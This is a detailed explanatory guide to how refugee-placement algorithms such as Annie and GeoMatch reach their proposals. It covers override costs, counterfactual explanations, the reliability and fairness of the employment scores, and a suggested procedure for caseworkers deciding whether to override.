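Some proposals will still look odd because places are limited. Two families in the same group may both have their best match, shown in the darkest green, in the same town, where there is room for only one of them. The other family is then matched to an office shown in a paler green, and the caseworker needs to know that the last places went to the first family.

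Large families can also look worse than they should. If the program subtracts 0.20 for each place used, a single person with a score of 0.50 has an adjusted score of 0.30, while a family of five with a score of 0.90 has one of −0.10. The family's tile is red because the family uses five places, but a caseworker might easily think the colour means poor job prospects. The published model counts an unmatched family as zero, so the program would leave a family unmatched rather than place it in a "red" office. Ahani and colleagues mention that a fixed bonus for each refugee placed could leave fewer people unmatched, though it would somewhat reduce employment.

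Colour is also too coarse for close decisions. With the prices in the table, case 1's adjusted scores for A, B and C are all positive, so all three would be green, and few people could tell the shade for 0.40 from the one for 0.35. The only exact figure shown for the family is the raw employment score, which the designers didn't want staff to rely on alone. Printing the override cost next to it would help. Staff who learned the first version may also misread red tiles, which in that version meant that the office lacked a service the family needed.

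HIAS's leadership welcomed the new version, but Ahani and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulations without caseworkers, so they did not measure whether the colours lead staff to make better overrides.

### Showing recent placements

Staff at one American agency tracked recent placements in their own spreadsheet. The agency was almost certainly Global Refuge, which Stanford Impact Labs names as the American agency where GeoMatch was in use. Immigration Policy Lab reports that GeoMatch already tracked placements there as they happened and balanced its proposals across the network. Staff still wanted to see the placement numbers. According to Stanford University, these now appear on the screen where staff review recommendations.

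The episode suggests that staff may not trust a program to take something into account unless they can see the figures. It also shows that a short explanation is sometimes enough. If a caseworker expects B and the program proposes C, the line "11 people placed in B in the last two weeks" may be all the explanation needed. The caseworker can also challenge that reason, perhaps because B has just hired two more people or because some of the 11 have had their travel cancelled.

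However, a count explains only the balancing part of a proposal. It doesn't show how much the family's job prospects are reduced to keep workloads even. Where a program combines job prospects, later arrivals and how full each place is into one score, as the Dutch version of GeoMatch does, the screen would have to show the three parts separately. A caseworker could then see, for instance, that B ranks first on employment and falls below C overall only because of its backlog.

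### Asking what would have to be different

Another way to explain a decision is to describe the smallest change that would have reversed it. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. It first became popular for predictions, such as a bank's estimate of whether a customer will repay a loan. *Counterfactual Explanations for Optimization-Based Decisions in the Context of the GDPR* (Korikov, Shleyfman and Beck, 2021) applied it to optimised decisions. In the paper's example, a patient with an appointment in three months asks why it can't be next month. The answer might be that the patient's medical urgency is level 3, and at level 5 the appointment would have been next month.

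Their mathematics comes from inverse optimisation. An ordinary matching program starts with the scores and looks for the best matching. An inverse one starts with the matching someone wants and looks for the smallest change in the scores that would make it the best. This is difficult in general, but Korikov and colleagues prove a shortcut for yes-or-no choices when only one score may change. If $\Delta$ is the fall in the best total when the program has to include the alternative, the score must rise to

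$$u'_{i\ell} = u_{i\ell} + \Delta$$

Raising the family's score at the alternative place adds the same amount to the total of every arrangement that sends them there and leaves all other totals unchanged. The best arrangement with the alternative therefore ties with the best one without it when the score has risen by $\Delta$, the override cost. For case 1, the score in A would have to be 0.80 instead of 0.60 to reach a tie. Solving the matching once more gives the caseworker both the override cost and the counterfactual.

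The result is easy to misuse because it concerns a single cell of the score table. Suppose better English would raise case 1's score in A to 0.80. It would probably raise the scores in B and C too, and if all three rose by 0.20, the best matching wouldn't change. It would then be false to say that the family would have gone to A with better English. To make such a statement, the software would have to change the family's record, predict all its scores again and rerun the matching. *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten, 2026) cites a 2023 paper by Forel, Parmentier and Vidal that studies counterfactuals that change the data behind the predictions.

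Korikov and colleagues allow only the questioner's own score to change, partly to protect other people's privacy. That makes sense when explaining a decision to a patient or a refugee family, but a caseworker is also responsible for the other families and needs to know which of them would move.

Inverse matching has also been used in refugee placement, but for a different purpose. In *Matchings, Predictions and Counterfactual Harm in Refugee Resettlement Processes*, Lee, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) started from simulated past placements and made the smallest changes to the employment predictions under which the best matching kept everyone who had found a job in their original location. They wanted to correct the predictions so that an algorithm would be less likely to do worse than the staff it replaced.

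Caseworkers may find counterfactuals about capacity more useful because they can sometimes act on them. For example, a counterfactual could show how many more places A would need before the program sent this family there. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems*, Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues (2025) studied explanations in which limits such as capacity may change. They proved that finding one is, in general, harder than solving the original problem, even if only one limit can change. Their exact method took up to a few hours on problems that involved choosing the most valuable set from 40 items without exceeding a weight limit.

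Goerigk and colleagues offer a faster approximation. On 125 problems of the same kind, its median time was 21 seconds, compared with 989 seconds for the exact method, and the changes it proposed were typically about 3% larger than necessary. It can also handle several changing limits at once. But on 13 other problems, it and the other quick methods missed an explanation that the exact method found. It also can't prove that no explanation exists.

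These results are less discouraging for placement than they sound, because the question about A involves only one number, the office's capacity. For such questions, Engelhardt and colleagues note that a program can try the possible values in order, starting with the one closest to the current value. For each value, it solves the problem twice, once without restricting the family's placement and once with the family in A, and stops when the totals agree. In the three-case example, it would stop after adding one place, when both totals are 1.50. At HIAS's size, each solution takes seconds, so a caseworker could have the answer quickly unless A would need many more places.

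### Ties, tangled limits and families who haven't arrived

Korikov and colleagues leave out cases in which the alternative is exactly as good as the original decision, because they consider it unsatisfying to explain that the program chose arbitrarily. That explanation may not satisfy a patient, but it is very useful to a caseworker, who can then rely on local knowledge because an override would not lower predicted employment. Software should therefore check for ties and report them, along with near-ties in which the difference is too small to matter given the errors in the scores.

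Ties also make it unclear how an override would affect the other families. With case 1 in A, two arrangements reach the total of 1.15. If case 2 goes to B and case 3 stays in C, case 2 loses 0.30 and nothing changes for case 3. If case 2 goes to C and case 3 to B, case 2 loses 0.35 and case 3 gains 0.05. A standard solver returns whichever arrangement it finds first, and a caseworker who sees only that one might think case 2 has to go there. One remedy is to have the program return the rematching that moves the fewest families, which would also make the result easier to check.

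An office may run short of housing, school seats and English classes at the same time, so removing only one of these limits changes nothing. The algorithm can also send a family to an office to meet that office's guaranteed minimum, for reasons unrelated to the family. In such cases, "A has no school seats" may be true but still mislead a caseworker, because finding a seat there may not change the match.

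When families differ in size, there may be no prices that explain the matching. Suppose A has two places. A couple scores 1.00 there, a single man scores 0.60, and both cases score zero everywhere else. The best matching gives both places in A to the couple. No price per place can explain this, because it would have to be at most 0.50 to keep the couple's adjusted score from being negative, and at least 0.60 to keep the single man from appearing to belong in A.

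Annie's prices are therefore approximate for families. The program multiplies the price of one place by the size of the family, but the true loss can be larger because each additional place taken may displace someone who needed it more. The error is usually small when an office has many places left. Ahani and colleagues found almost the same total employment whether they treated families as units or split them into individuals. This is good evidence that the placements are sound overall, but weaker evidence that the estimated loss from a single override is accurate in September, when an office may have six places left and a family of five is waiting.

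The hardest part to explain is why a program may keep places in A empty for future families. The program simulates these families by drawing at random from past arrivals, so nobody can look them up or ask whether they need A more. Aydın and colleagues discuss a similar problem in disaster relief, where survivors may see supplies held back for a second emergency as delay or neglect. A caseworker with a family on the list and an empty place in A could reasonably feel the same.

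The program could show what its proposal assumes about which families will arrive. Suppose case 1 is waiting, case 3 will certainly come, and case 2 may or may not. Sending case 1 to B rather than A produces 0.20 more expected employment if case 2 comes and 0.05 less if it doesn't, so B is the better choice as long as the chance of case 2 coming is above one in five. A caseworker may well have a view on whether people like case 2 are still arriving. Listing the simulated families wouldn't help much, because a caseworker can't verify them.

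The same approach works for the total number of arrivals. Ahani and colleagues suggest that a faster version of Annie could have a slider for the expected number that updates the proposals as the user moves it. The case for B is weak if lowering the forecast by a tenth changes the proposal to A, particularly in a year when staff already distrust the official figure. If the proposal is still B when the forecast is halved, the caseworker can stop worrying about the forecast and look at the scores instead.

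## Explaining what the employment score rests on

The scores in the three-case example are invented, so nobody has reason to doubt that case 1 scores 0.10 higher in A than in B. A real score comes from a model fitted to old records. A gap of 0.10 between two real offices may reflect hundreds of earlier placements or may be mostly chance, and the caseworker sees the same number either way. Before a caseworker can challenge a score, someone has to explain what it predicts, which facts it uses and how much evidence supports it.

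### What counts as finding work

At HIAS, the score predicts whether a refugee will have a job 90 days after arrival. In Switzerland it predicts employment over three years, and in the Netherlands it predicts any employment in the first year. The Dutch year starts when the refugee moves into municipal housing, which may be long after arrival. A single day's work counts as employment in the Dutch measure, according to the technical documentation that Alajak and colleagues obtained.

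Suppose one refugee works for a day in the second month and never again. Another spends a year on language classes and training, then starts a permanent job in month 14. The Dutch definition counts the first as a success and the second as a failure. The American measure would also miss the second refugee's job, which only the Swiss period is long enough to include.

The Dutch documentation justifies its choice with the goal of "long-term and lasting success". Alajak and colleagues reply that the Dutch statistics office counts someone as employed in its monitor of wellbeing only after six months of working at least 12 hours a week. Their objection is fair, because although an early job may well lead to a steady one, the score can't distinguish a region with many short temporary jobs from one with fewer jobs that last.

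A caseworker also needs to know what score is typical. Of the 498 HIAS refugees whom Trapp and colleagues used to test their model, 159 (32%) found work. The Dutch project aims to raise first-year employment by four percentage points, which its plan describes as an improvement of one third, so the starting rate must be about 12%. A score of 0.25 for one adult is therefore below average at HIAS but about twice the average in the Netherlands.

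### Which facts go in

The model never receives most of the detail in HIAS's records. The researchers reduced at least 31 types of medical condition to whether a person has any condition and how many (up to five). Someone with well-controlled diabetes and someone who has lost their sight can therefore have identical medical entries. Language skills become a yes or no for English and a count of languages spoken, and education has four levels. The model also uses age, sex, family size, number of children and whether the person is a single parent. The data that HIAS supplied didn't include previous occupation, so a welder and a bookkeeper who match on everything else get the same score as each other at any given office.

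The Dutch model does use work experience. *Promising Link with GeoMatch* (2024), an Algorithm Register entry that gives COA's own account, lists it with education, sex, marital status, date of birth, country of origin, mother tongue and reception status. According to the entry, staff, rather than the model, consider where the refugee already knows people and where they want to live. Staff also handle medical advice, and the documents that Alajak and colleagues reproduce name no health variables.

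Neither model uses current vacancies. The American one includes national unemployment and employment rates, which are the same for every office. Alajak and colleagues object that the Dutch databases record how earlier refugees fared in each region but not what employers there need. Past results reflect local demand, but with a delay. If a food plant closed last month, the jobs it once gave refugees will count in the town's favour until newer records outweigh them.

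### Twenty offices and 2,486 people

Trapp and colleagues trained their model on 2,486 people who arrived over seven years, an average of about 18 per office per year. They sensibly excluded refugees with relatives in the country, although this reduced an already small sample. Relatives help newcomers find jobs, so including these refugees would have made the model overestimate the chances of finding work for people who know nobody.

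Only seven of HIAS's twenty offices had received at least 200 refugees, so the researchers treated the other thirteen as a single location. The model's other inputs describe the refugee or the national economy, so a given refugee has the same score in all thirteen offices.

If Annie proposes one of the thirteen offices rather than another, the reason may be a language rule or the number of places left, but not better job prospects for the family. A caseworker who knows that a hospital near one of these offices is hiring cleaners has information that the model lacks. Moving the family to that office doesn't lower predicted employment, as long as the office has room and the move doesn't force another family out of one of the seven larger offices.

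For those seven, the model does estimate differences, but from few people. About 26% of the training sample had found work. At that rate, if two offices each have records for 200 refugees, the difference between their employment rates has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, even before the model uses any information about the individual. That is almost as large as the 0.10 gap that makes A look better than B for case 1.

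The number of *similar* people is even smaller. Two sexes, four regions of origin and four levels of education make 32 combinations, so 200 people spread evenly would leave about six in each. If two of the six found work, the true rate for such people could plausibly be anything from 4% to 78%. To avoid relying on six people, the model assumes that schooling, for example, has the same effect in every office unless the records contain strong evidence that it doesn't. This assumption is reasonable and usually better than the alternative, but it means that a score for an unusual refugee in a particular office is based mostly on other kinds of people, or people in other places.

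### How a good model can be wrong about places

The model did well by the usual standards on the 2017 arrivals. For a randomly chosen pair of people, one who found work and one who didn't, it gave the person who found work a higher score about 80% of the time. Its predictions added up to 158 people in work, and the actual number was 159, though it overestimated the chances of people with very high scores.

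These figures are little help in judging whether the model chooses well between offices. Trapp and colleagues also tested an ordinary regression that ignored location, and it ranked the pair correctly 79% of the time. That regression gives each person the same score everywhere, so it would be useless for placement, yet it is nearly as accurate as the model. The score is accurate mostly because some people find work more easily than others wherever they live.

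The researchers' table has a more encouraging figure for the share of wrong yes-or-no predictions, which is 20% for the placement model and 26% for the regression without locations. But the table also shows that the placement model identified 45% of the people who found work and that 64% of its positive predictions were right. With 159 of 498 people employed, those two figures imply an error rate of about 26% for the placement model as well. One of the published numbers must be wrong, and the case for the location-specific part of the model depends partly on which one it is.

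The model has to compare different people who went to different offices, and this comparison can mislead if staff chose the destinations for reasons missing from the data. Suppose caseworkers tended to send people with factory experience to one office. Those people might have found work quickly anywhere, but because the data don't include their experience, the model would attribute their success to the office.

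Software can at least show the uncertainty that comes from having few records. Trapp and colleagues drew a thousand new training samples at random from the original, allowing repeats, and refitted the model on each. This gave a range of predictions for every person, but Annie's published screens show only a single number. For an override, the most useful figure would be the range of the difference between two offices' scores, which the program can get by subtracting one score from the other in each of the thousand models. If office A scores higher than office B in 950 of them, the gap is unlikely to be due to having few records. If A scores higher in only 600, the caseworker should give the gap little weight.

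When the researchers used the same thousand models to check the total for a whole year, expected employment stayed within 2% of the original estimate in almost all scenarios. This is reassuring for the agency's director but much less so for one family, because errors that cancel out over hundreds of people don't cancel out over two.

Scores for proposed locations are also somewhat too high on average, because a program that looks for high scores will often pick locations whose scores are overestimates. Suppose a refugee's true chance of work is 0.30 everywhere, and the model produces eight scores (one for each of the seven larger offices and one for the rest), each with a typical error of 0.05. The highest of the eight will be about 0.37 on average. If the program picks that location, the caseworker will see a score of about 0.37, although the true chance is 0.30.

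### The Dutch documents

The most detailed argument about what a placement score rests on concerns the Netherlands. Working with journalists from Follow the Money, an investigative news outlet, Alajak and colleagues obtained 35 documents through freedom-of-information requests between 2023 and 2025. COA (2024) took nine months to decide on a request from November 2023. It released part of the material and withheld the rest, citing the privacy of staff and residents, business information that companies had supplied in confidence, and financial interests. Despite several requests, the researchers never got the final list of variables in the model.

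They did get an appendix with 35 charts, one for each labour market region. Each chart ranks the variables by importance, meaning roughly how much the model's predictions for that region improved when it split people by that variable. Across the regions, the most important variables were age and the month and year of the placement. Country of origin, language, sex and marital status also ranked high. Experience in particular industries ranked low, even where one would expect it to matter. In the region around Eindhoven, a centre of the technology industry, experience in IT was less than a fifth as important as age or marital status. In Food Valley, known for agriculture and food science, experience in farming had almost no importance.

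This result fits poorly with COA's project plan, which presents the tool as a way to match skills to regional labour markets. Stanford Impact Labs also introduces GeoMatch by asking which skills might suit local industries. Alajak and colleagues conclude that the algorithm does not match people by skills "in any meaningful way", and that personal characteristics protected by European anti-discrimination law drive its predictions.

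Dutch caseworkers can't judge this for themselves, because COA and the developer agreed not to give them the charts. The reason given in the technical documentation is that "focusing too much on individual predictions would present an incomplete picture" of what COA wants GeoMatch to achieve. That is an odd reason to withhold these charts, which contain no individual predictions. The worry is partly justified, because a proposal also depends on later arrivals and on how full each region is, and staff who saw only a family's chance of work would reject many proposals for the wrong reason. But that is a reason to show staff those other factors as well.

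Neither COA nor the Immigration Policy Lab appears to have published a reply to the article. The researchers thank two people from each organisation for answering questions at a conference in May 2025, but don't report what those people said about these criticisms. COA's side therefore has to come from its register entry, which predates the article. In it, COA says that it checks monthly for unintended effects such as discrimination, and that an employee considers other factors and makes the decision.

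### What an importance chart can show

The charts are good evidence about the model, but not for everything that Alajak and colleagues infer from them. Each chart covers a single region. The one for Twente shows what separates refugees there who found work from those who didn't. But a caseworker wants to know why the program sent a family to Twente rather than Groningen, and a variable can rank first in the charts for both regions without influencing that choice.

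Age could be such a variable. If being 25 rather than 55 raises a person's chance of work by 0.15 in every region, age will rank high on all 35 charts. But it won't change any proposal, because when the program has to place every case, only the differences between a family's scores across regions affect the matching. The month and year of placement have even less scope to change a proposal, since they are the same for everyone on the list that week. They can do so only by reflecting that one region's job market has improved faster than another's.

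HIAS's published figures show that the two kinds of influence can differ widely. In the version of the model that uses decision trees, age has the highest importance, at 24% of the total, and speaking English has one of the lowest, at 2%. In the regression version, English has its own weight in at least six of the seven larger offices, while age has very few location-specific weights. The models differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, a caseworker who relied on the importance table would dismiss English, even though it may be among the facts that most often determine the choice between offices. Trapp and colleagues warn against reading the table as a measure of relevance, because most of the variables are strongly correlated.

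Importance also depends on how common a characteristic is. Suppose 2% of refugees in a region have worked in IT and that this raises their chance of a job from 0.12 to 0.40. Suppose also that men's chances are 0.18 and women's 0.06. Sex is then more than twice as important as IT experience, measured by the reduction in squared error, because it applies to everyone. But for a refugee who has worked in IT, that experience raises the chance of a job by more than twice the gap between men and women. The Dutch model strengthens this effect by splitting work experience into about a dozen industries. Tree models also tend to favour age, because they can divide people at any age but can divide a yes-or-no variable in only one way.

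So the charts would look much the same whether skills decide the placement of a few people or of nobody. Dilution can't be the whole explanation, however, because the model also splits origin and language into many variables, and these rank high. To settle the matter, one could remove work experience from the data, rerun a past year's placements and count how many proposals change. If hardly any do, Alajak and colleagues are right about skills.

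Their argument about women has a similar gap. They observe that "male" ranks high and "female" doesn't appear at all, and infer that the model has learned a strong positive link between being male and finding work. But a yes-or-no variable for "male" already records who is a woman, so a second variable for "female" would add nothing. An importance chart also doesn't show whether a variable raises or lowers the predicted chance of employment, so the chart would look identical for a region where women found more work than men. The inference is probably correct, but it needs other evidence.

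Yet sex can influence placements even if no region suits men or women better. When a person's chance of employment is low everywhere, it usually varies little between regions. So if women's chances are lower than men's, a program that maximises total expected employment will tend to give men the last places in the better regions. Alajak and colleagues don't make this argument, but it is stronger than the one they base on the charts.

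### Country of origin, language and ethnicity

According to a risk assessment that the consultancy Berenschot wrote for COA in 2024, GeoMatch doesn't use race, ethnicity or religion directly, but does use country of birth and language, which can stand in for them. One of the variables on the charts is whether a person speaks Kurmanji, a Kurdish language, which seems little different from asking whether the person is Kurdish. Utrecht University quotes another passage from the documents, which says that some variables "unmistakably relate to the ethnicity of those involved" and create a high risk of discrimination.

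According to its register entry, COA uses data on ethnicity and religion only to check the algorithm for bias, not to develop it. These checks need the data, since nobody can measure whether a program treats Kurds worse without knowing who is Kurdish. But the statement doesn't address proxies such as mother tongue, which can lead a model to treat ethnic groups differently even if it never receives anyone's ethnicity.

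A footnote in the technical documentation is the best evidence of how much sensitive predictors such as religion and ethnicity matter. The developer projected that GeoMatch would save €5.3 million a year through lower welfare payments and higher tax revenue, or €4.5 million without those predictors. Alajak and colleagues take the difference as proof that ethnic profiling is central to the project's business case.

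Unlike the charts, the two figures measure the effect on placements, because the savings come from sending people to different regions. They show that information about religion and ethnicity changes some matches, and that about 85% of the projected benefit remains without it. Calling this information "central" therefore seems too strong. But if COA keeps to its statement in the register, the higher figure describes a version of the tool that COA has ruled out, and nobody should use that figure to justify the version in use. A third figure, for a model without country of origin and language, would be more useful than either, but the researchers don't report one.

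Staff need to know when a refugee's origin made the difference, because the score doesn't distinguish between the reasons a group did well or badly in a region. Eritreans may have done well in one region because their community helps newcomers find jobs, and badly in another because employers wouldn't hire them. A program that acts on the bad record will keep sending Eritreans elsewhere.

### Refugees who moved

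The developer removed people who had moved to a second or third region from the Dutch training data, reasoning that nobody could tell which region to credit for a later job. About 20% of refugees in the Netherlands move, according to a 2018 study by the country's economic policy bureau that Alajak and colleagues cite. They argue that leaving these people out hides bad matches, so the algorithm favours regions where refugees stay over regions where they succeed.

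The first half of the argument is a sound warning. If a region receives 100 refugees, 20 leave because they can't find work, and 16 of the remaining 80 have jobs, the success rate in the model's data is 20%, when the true rate is 16%. But people also leave for better jobs, and then the region may look worse than it is. The bias affects proposals only if it differs between regions. The researchers also report that refugees moved regardless of income. If moving is in fact unrelated to how people are faring, leaving movers out reduces the amount of data but causes little bias.

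A model trained only on people who stayed has no examples of people who left, so it can't learn to predict who will stay. It estimates the chance of finding work *if* the family remains in the region. That condition is worth printing next to the score, so that a caseworker who hears that a family plans to join a sister in Rotterdam as soon as possible can see that their score for Groningen doesn't mean much.

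### Explaining the gap between two locations

A caseworker who asks why a family scores higher in A than in B needs an explanation of that difference for that family. The usual tool is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide the gains from cooperation among the members of a group. Applied to a prediction, it assigns each fact about a person a share of the difference between that person's score and the average score.

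Suppose case 1 consists of two adults who speak some English and have worked in food processing. In this invented breakdown, the first row is the average for past cases with two adults:

| | A | B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average two-adult case | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| The adults' ages | +0.04 | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| Some English | +0.11 | 0.00 | +0.11 |
| Food-processing experience | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.03 |
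| **Case 1** | **0.60** | **0.50** | **0.10** |

The figure for English comes from adding the facts one at a time. Suppose that adding English first, to the average case, widens A's lead over B from 0.02 to 0.12, a change of 0.10. If the software adds food-processing experience first, A's lead becomes −0.02, and English then raises it to 0.10, a change of 0.12. The two changes differ because the facts interact, and the Shapley value is their average, 0.11. Age doesn't change the lead in any order. With more facts there are many more orders, so software usually estimates the average from a sample of them.

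The last column is the one to show caseworkers. Age improves the family's prospects in both places, so it is not a reason to choose one over the other, but an importance chart might have ranked it first.

The "+0.11 for English" describes how the model behaves, not the effect of English on employment. If the English speakers whom staff sent to A also tended to have more schooling, and the model didn't separate the two properly, some of the 0.11 is due to education. The breakdown also depends on how the software fills in the facts it hasn't added yet. Comparing the family with all past cases can give a different answer from comparing it with past cases of the same nationality. The uncertainty in the scores also carries over to these figures. If the gap of 0.10 could easily be 0.02 or 0.18, there is little point in discussing the 0.03 for food processing.

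The table also does not explain why the program proposed B. It gives reasons for preferring A, but the program chose B because case 2 would lose more by giving up its place in A. A Shapley value for the scores has to appear next to the effect on other families, or it will look like an argument for an override.

### A sample explanation card

The card below combines these pieces for case 1. All its figures are invented, and it assumes a program that records work experience, which HIAS's published model doesn't. The count of similar cases uses a simple rule that staff can check. The range applies to the difference between the two locations because the caseworker is comparing them.

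| **Case 1: two adults** | **Proposed location: B** |
|---|---|
| What the score predicts | How many of the two adults will have a job 90 days after arrival, if they stay in the area. It says nothing about pay, hours or how long the job lasts. |
| Scores | A 0.60, B 0.50, C 0.30. The average two-adult case scores 0.47 in A and 0.45 in B. |
| Why not A? | A has one place left. If case 1 takes it, case 1 gains 0.10 and other families lose 0.30. |
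| Why case 1 scores higher in A than in B | English speakers have done better in A (+0.11). People with food-processing experience have done slightly better in B (−0.03). These are patterns in past records and may have other causes. |
| Past cases behind the scores | Adults with some English and the same level of education: 38 in A, 21 in B. |
| How sure is the gap between A and B? | Probably between −0.02 and 0.22. A scored higher in 910 of 1,000 versions of the model. |
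| Facts used | Age, sex, family size, education, English, region of origin, work experience, number of medical conditions. |
| Facts not used | Type or severity of illness, friends or relatives nearby, the family's wishes, childcare, current vacancies. |
| Records used | Arrivals from 2018 to 2024. Later changes in local employment have no effect on the scores. |

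## Deciding whether to override

The card for case 1 shows that if the family moved to A, it would gain 0.10 and other families would lose 0.30. Whether to make the move anyway depends on what information the caseworker has that the program lacks, and on what the agency wants for families besides a job.

The best evidence on how often staff override, and why, comes from Switzerland. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,000 cases that officers placed between January 2020 and June 2023. The officers saw GeoMatch's proposal for half the cases and a random canton under the same quotas for the other half, without knowing which was which. They overrode about 60 proposals (3%), and in many of their notes they cited family ties, reunification rules or a medical need. They rejected the random cantons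 no more often than the optimised ones (2.7% against 3.5%), so they probably weren't objecting to poor job prospects.

Other agencies will probably have a higher override rate. The trial covered only free cases, which made up about a third of adult placements in the Swiss fast-track procedure, so it left out most families with a special reason to be in one canton. Swiss officers also work from the register without meeting the applicants, so they have few chances to learn something that the program lacks. A caseworker who has interviewed the family will have more reasons to object, though not all of them will be good.

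### A procedure

The steps below are a suggestion, not any agency's rule. The quick checks come first because they often end the matter.

1. Check the facts. Compare the family's record with the file, or ask the family about ages, languages, the arrival date and linked cases. Correct any errors and run the matching again.
2. Check the requirements that no job prospect could outweigh, such as medical care, language support, safety and close relatives. At Global Refuge, according to Immigration Policy Lab, staff also looked for offices that offered counselling to survivors of trauma.
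3. Ask whether the model already uses the reason. The card lists the facts it uses and some that it doesn't.
4. Look at the override cost and at which families would have to move.
5. Choose the remedy that solves the problem at the lowest cost to other families.
6. Write down the reason, in words specific enough for a colleague to check later.

A failed requirement in step 2 usually rules out one location but doesn't determine where the family should go instead. Suppose a man who has threatened case 1 lives in B. Marking B as unsuitable for this family and rematching is safer than choosing A straight away. The program then proposes C, for a total of 1.20, whereas the total with the family in A is 1.15. The threat justifies avoiding B, but a caseworker who prefers A to C needs a further reason. There may well be one, since the family's own score is 0.60 in A and only 0.30 in C.

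### What each kind of reason justifies

| Kind of reason | Example | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | The record says the adults speak English, and they don't | Correcting the record and rematching |
| Missing information | An employer in A has promised one of the adults a job | An override, if the information is worth more than the override cost |
| Changed capacity | An office has lost two of its staff | Changing that office's limit and rematching everyone |
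| A value other than employment | A sister lives in A | An override at a known price |

Correcting wrong data can weaken the case for an override as easily as strengthen it. In the invented breakdown for case 1, A scores higher than B because of the family's recorded English. If the caseworker phones the family and finds that neither adult speaks English, A's score drops slightly below B's, and the reason for wanting A disappears.

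Most people who defend human judgement are thinking of information the algorithm lacks, and some of that information can matter a great deal. *Human-Centric Decision Support Tools* (2021), which describes the first version of Annie, gives the example of an office that doesn't offer a family's language but does offer a similar one. A caseworker who knows that the family will understand the similar language can lock the placement despite the mismatch. In Switzerland, the model's data included each person's native language but not whether they had learned German or French. Bansak and colleagues cite research in which placing people on the side of the German–French language border that matched their language skills more than doubled their employment over five years. An officer who sees in the file that a refugee went to school in French therefore has a strong reason to reject a German-speaking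 canton.

A change in capacity affects everyone who might go to the office, so the caseworker should change the limit and leave the placements to the program. For example, if A can find a second place, the program sends case 1 there and the total rises from 1.35 to 1.50. Forcing case 1 into A's only place would put the family in the same town but lower the total to 1.15.

American offices could exceed their capacity by 10%, but the program may already have used that room. In earlier simulations of the American system, Bansak and colleagues found that two matching methods each put between two and five offices over that limit in a year. If staff keep moving families away from the same busy office, the agency should adjust the program's balancing instead, because balancing reduces employment only slightly and each override has its own drawbacks.

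An override made for reasons other than employment can be justified even if it reduces the expected number of jobs. If case 1 has a sister in A, the caseworker may decide that living near her is worth losing 0.20 of an expected job. Five such overrides would mean about one fewer job, which an agency might gladly accept for reuniting five families. The actual loss may also be smaller, because relatives help newcomers find work and the HIAS model was trained only on refugees who had no relatives nearby.

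### What the information has to be worth

When the reason for an override is about work, the caseworker can test it with arithmetic. With case 1 in B, cases 2 and 3 reach 0.85 between them, and with case 1 in A they reach 0.55. Moving case 1 to A therefore raises total employment only if

$$u_{1A} + 0.55 > u_{1B} + 0.85, \quad\text{that is,}\quad u_{1A} - u_{1B} > 0.30$$

The model's estimate of the difference is 0.10. If the score in B is right, the caseworker's information has to show that the true score in A is above 0.80 instead of 0.60.

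A job offer could do that. Suppose the 0.60 is the sum of the two adults' chances, 0.40 and 0.20, and an employer in A has promised the first adult a job. The score becomes 1.20 if the promise holds and stays at 0.60 if it falls through. The expected score passes 0.80 once the promise is more than one-third likely to hold, so even a fairly unreliable employer's promise is reason enough. But the promise has to be to this family. If the employer would hire anyone the agency sends, case 2 could fill the vacancy too, and the offer gives case 1 no better claim to A.

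Information that raises the family's score equally in both towns doesn't support moving them from B to A either. A forklift licence that adds 0.20 in each town leaves the difference at 0.10. Evidence that the family would do worse in B is a reason to move them, but in this example never to A, because the best matching sends them to C if their true score in B is below 0.35.

General distrust of the model is also not enough. The card gives a range of −0.02 to 0.22 for the gap between A and B. Even if the gap is 0.22, the override would lower the total by 0.08, assuming the other families' scores are right. The scores are rough, but to justify an override, a caseworker needs a reason to believe they are wrong in a particular direction.

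### Reasons that weigh less than they seem

The most common weak reason for an override is probably a fact the model has already counted. "They speak English, and English speakers do well in A" is true of case 1, but it already accounts for 0.11 of the family's lead there. Counting it again would raise the score in A to 0.71, which is still below the threshold.

Staff can also allow for later arrivals twice. Ahani and colleagues suggest that HIAS staff may have treated roughly the last 9% of capacity as a reserve that they were reluctant to use. In fiscal 2019, when arrivals reached only 84% of capacity, that habit may have left good places empty. It made some sense when nobody was planning for later arrivals. The current version of Annie already holds places back for them, so a caseworker who keeps more free "just in case" duplicates that reserve.

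Another common reason to override is to place a family near compatriots. Research cited by Bansak and colleagues found that placing refugees in a canton with a 10% larger network of people from their own country raised their chance of employment after three years by about 0.3 percentage points. That effect is real but very small compared with an override that lowers the predicted chance of employment by 0.20, or 20 percentage points. The family may want compatriots nearby for company, which is a good reason, but the caseworker should then record it as a value other than employment.

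A caseworker may also remember a couple much like case 1 who moved to A and were both working within a month. The card shows 38 similar adults in A. If 30% of them found work, that is about 11 people, and adding the couple would raise the rate to about 33.5%. The score for two adults would rise from 0.60 to about 0.67. To get above 0.80, the caseworker would need to know of at least five more adults who found work, and none who didn't. The couple may also already be among the 38.

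There is little evidence that staff's general sense of where people will find work is more accurate than the model. In the LIRS simulation from *Outcome-Driven Dynamic Refugee Assignment with Allocation Balancing*, staff's actual placements reached 69% of the best possible employment score, and random placements reached 67%. The comparison is a little unfair to staff, because they weren't trying to maximise employment and the model's scores can't reflect anything they knew that the model didn't. The result is still a reason to ask for a specific fact before overriding on employment grounds.

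### Correcting the forecast instead of the placements

A caseworker may doubt a proposal because they doubt how many people will come. HIAS's arrivals were 65% of its approved capacity in fiscal 2017 and 46% in fiscal 2018. Its staff expected the 2017 drop before the government revised the figures, so Annie lets them enter their own forecast.

The official corrections were inaccurate as well as late. The 2017 revision cut too far, and arrivals ended at 103% of the new capacities. The 2018 revision hardly changed the total, so arrivals still came to only 48% of it. A statistical model could not have done much better. HIAS had records for about 15 fiscal years, and Ahani and colleagues point out that elections and new crises don't show up in past arrivals. Staff who follow the news and know something about the cases in the pipeline have more information than such a model would.

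When the forecast is too high, the program overvalues places at the best offices and keeps some open for people who won't arrive. If a caseworker responds by moving families into those offices one at a time, the places go to families whose files happen to be open or whose caseworker is the most persistent. If the caseworker lowers the forecast instead, the program recalculates the value of every place and gives the places to the families who gain most from them. In the three-case example, once the chance that case 2 will arrive falls below one in five, the program proposes A for case 1 without an override.

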